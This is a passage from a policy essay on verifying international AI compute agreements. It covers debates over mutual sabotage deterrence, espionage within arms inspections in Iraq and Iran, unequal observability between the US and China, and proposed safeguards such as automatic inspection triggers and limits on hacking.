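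Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose a treaty, but they think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, so that nobody had to rely on espionage alone. They suggest AI inspectors that could examine code on site and report only whether the project was dangerous. They also say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is too optimistic for a disguised site or one below 10 megawatts.

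Much of the criticism concerns what spies can see. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, the institute that produced the draft treaty, says the key assumption is that there is a stage of AI progress that rivals can both detect and stop in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips would miss advances in algorithms, such as those behind DeepSeek's R1, and that progress may come too fast and in too many places to follow. Arnold also sees "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival and stealing its secrets to get ahead.

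Poor observation would be especially dangerous here. Suppose a leader thinks that ignoring a real bid for superintelligence would be 99 times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. The leader would then favor sabotage whenever the probability of a real bid was above 1%. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, a single flag was enough to put a site above that threshold, so the leader would have reason to sabotage all 51 or so flagged sites, even though about 50 of them were innocent.

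Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart.

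Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare attacks anyway, because that is their job, and agreed warnings and inspections would at least make their behaviour more predictable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive stage, when AI systems do all the research on their successors, to last months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection.

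The reply is persuasive for a world with no agreement. But if two states have already agreed to limits, each needs to be able to see the other's sites, and a state that expects its visible sites to become targets has a reason to hide some. The dispute is then about whether states should be allowed to protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings against heavy fortification, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller want the opposite, an AI industry resilient enough that attacking it isn't worthwhile. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

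Resilience seems to make an agreement easier to check, because a state that can survive an attack on any one site can more safely tell inspectors where all its sites are. Better security would also keep out the other side's hackers, so that side would need more inspection rights in exchange.

### Spies among the inspectors: Iraq in the 1990s

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, had no experts or aircraft of its own, so governments lent it both. The United States flew U-2 spy planes on its behalf. From 1996 its inspectors also carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units that were moving documents and equipment to hide them. The eavesdropping helped the inspectors understand how Iraq concealed things. But those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were just as useful to Washington for overthrowing him.

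In January 1999 US officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military for about three years without telling the commission. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country.

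By then the inspections had collapsed. Iraq had stopped cooperating in 1998, and Butler withdrew the staff that December, just before four days of American and British bombing. Iraq didn't let UN inspectors back until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed them for years before the revelations, so the spying can't explain the whole breakdown, but it gave Iraq's complaints a basis in fact and made it harder for other governments to defend the commission.

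The secret listening also hurt the agencies, because it helped to discredit the inspections they relied on for much of their information about Iraq's weapons programmes. A US Senate inquiry found in 2004 that the agencies had no human source in Iraq reporting on those programmes after 1998. When the inspectors left, American analysts fell back on old information and sources such as Curveball.

### Iran's accusations in 2025

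On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian media published papers they said came from a captured Israeli archive, and accused the IAEA of giving Israel the names of scientists Israel later killed. Iranian officials also said the agency's critical report had prepared the ground for the war.

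Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, rejected the charge of taking sides. He said the report could hardly serve as a basis for military action, which was a political decision. No independent body has confirmed the claim about the names, and Israel had other ways to get them. For example, Fereydoon Abbasi, a scientist who died in the June attacks, had been on a public UN sanctions list since 2007.

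Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July, and the inspectors left two days later. The agency then lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in bombs. The United States did spy through UNSCOM in Iraq, while the claims about the IAEA remain unproven, but both countries ended up without inspectors.

An attacker could use an inspectorate's work without a leak. The IAEA's reports to its board name the sites it visits, and journalists regularly obtain the reports. Under an AI agreement, the register of declared clusters would be a fairly complete list of targets. The draft treaty would give the United States and China everything its technical body receives, unfiltered, to support their own verification. Nobody could accuse the body of secretly favouring either country, but every smaller member would know that its declarations went straight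 to two of the world's strongest intelligence services.

### Who can watch whom

Open societies are easier to spy on. American developers publish their plans, local governments publish building permits, and Arnold calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax". China can watch its own citizens with few legal limits, and its companies must help the state when asked. The United States does have more capable satellites and control over much of the chip supply, and Chinese companies often publish their models. Still, a secret project would probably be harder to detect in China than in the United States.

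This inequality should make Beijing more confident that Washington is keeping its promises, which helps an agreement. But American officials may resist a deal that China can check easily and they can't, and they may demand more inspections to compensate.

Most countries can't do much of this monitoring themselves, which is why some of them opposed national technical means in the test-ban talks. Baker and colleagues answer that these countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, and the Cold War offers some support for this. In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned Washington about South Africa's test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure then stopped the test.

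Two years later an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel decided the flash probably wasn't nuclear. Several American intelligence analysts disagreed, and many historians suspect an Israeli test that Washington preferred not to confirm. Other governments had no comparable data to check.

Relying on rivals to expose each other's violations should work best when only one of them cheats. It works badly if both cheat, because each might keep quiet for fear of provoking the other, and a third country would take their silence as a sign that both were complying. This approach also wouldn't reveal much about violations by either side's allies.

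### Limiting the damage

The UN changed its rules after UNSCOM. The commission's successor, which started work under Hans Blix in 2000, employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Blix took leads from intelligence agencies but as a rule gave them nothing back. But an agency that hears nothing can't learn from its mistakes and may stop sending leads. As a compromise, inspectors could tell it only what every member of the agreement hears, such as whether they found a violation.

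An AI inspectorate might struggle to keep its staff independent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An inspectorate that couldn't afford such engineers would be tempted to borrow experts from governments or developers. UNSCOM came to have spies on its teams by borrowing experts from governments.

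Accepting leads from several states would reduce any one country's influence and make it harder for the accused to guess who had informed on it. It would help less if the states were allies passing on the same report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead propose automatic triggers. An unexplained jump in a region's power use, for example, would prompt an inspection without any government making an accusation. Spies would no longer be needed to start an inspection, but the triggers would depend on data from the state under suspicion, and ordinary factories would set off many of them.

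The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission is a good model for handling complaints because it let American and Soviet officials raise suspicions in private. The Soviet Union complained there about shelters that hid work on American missile silos, and in 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by about half. When the United States objected to a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles, the activity stopped. But the commission couldn't settle a deliberate violation. American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union didn't admit until 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

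The draft AI treaty would speed this up by requiring an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. This process works for an honest mistake, but it also gives a government time to move hidden servers, so a complainant with good evidence should ask for an inspection at the same time.

Limits on hacking are the hardest remedy to design. EU Cyber Direct's *Shades of Grey* separates espionage from covert action and recommends that diplomats discuss both. A compute agreement could apply that distinction by banning intrusion into cooling and power controls, the theft of models, and the planting of destructive code. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a naval precedent. It let their warships keep shadowing each other closely but barred them from aiming their guns at each other in mock attacks.

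A promise not to plant hidden code would be difficult to verify, because a company may not find the code for years, whereas a ship's captain can see where a gun is pointing. But a victim that did find hidden code would have clear grounds for complaint. Governments would find the promise easier to keep if they had less need to break in, and a trusted power meter at a declared site would provide much of the information they might otherwise look for in the site's control system.
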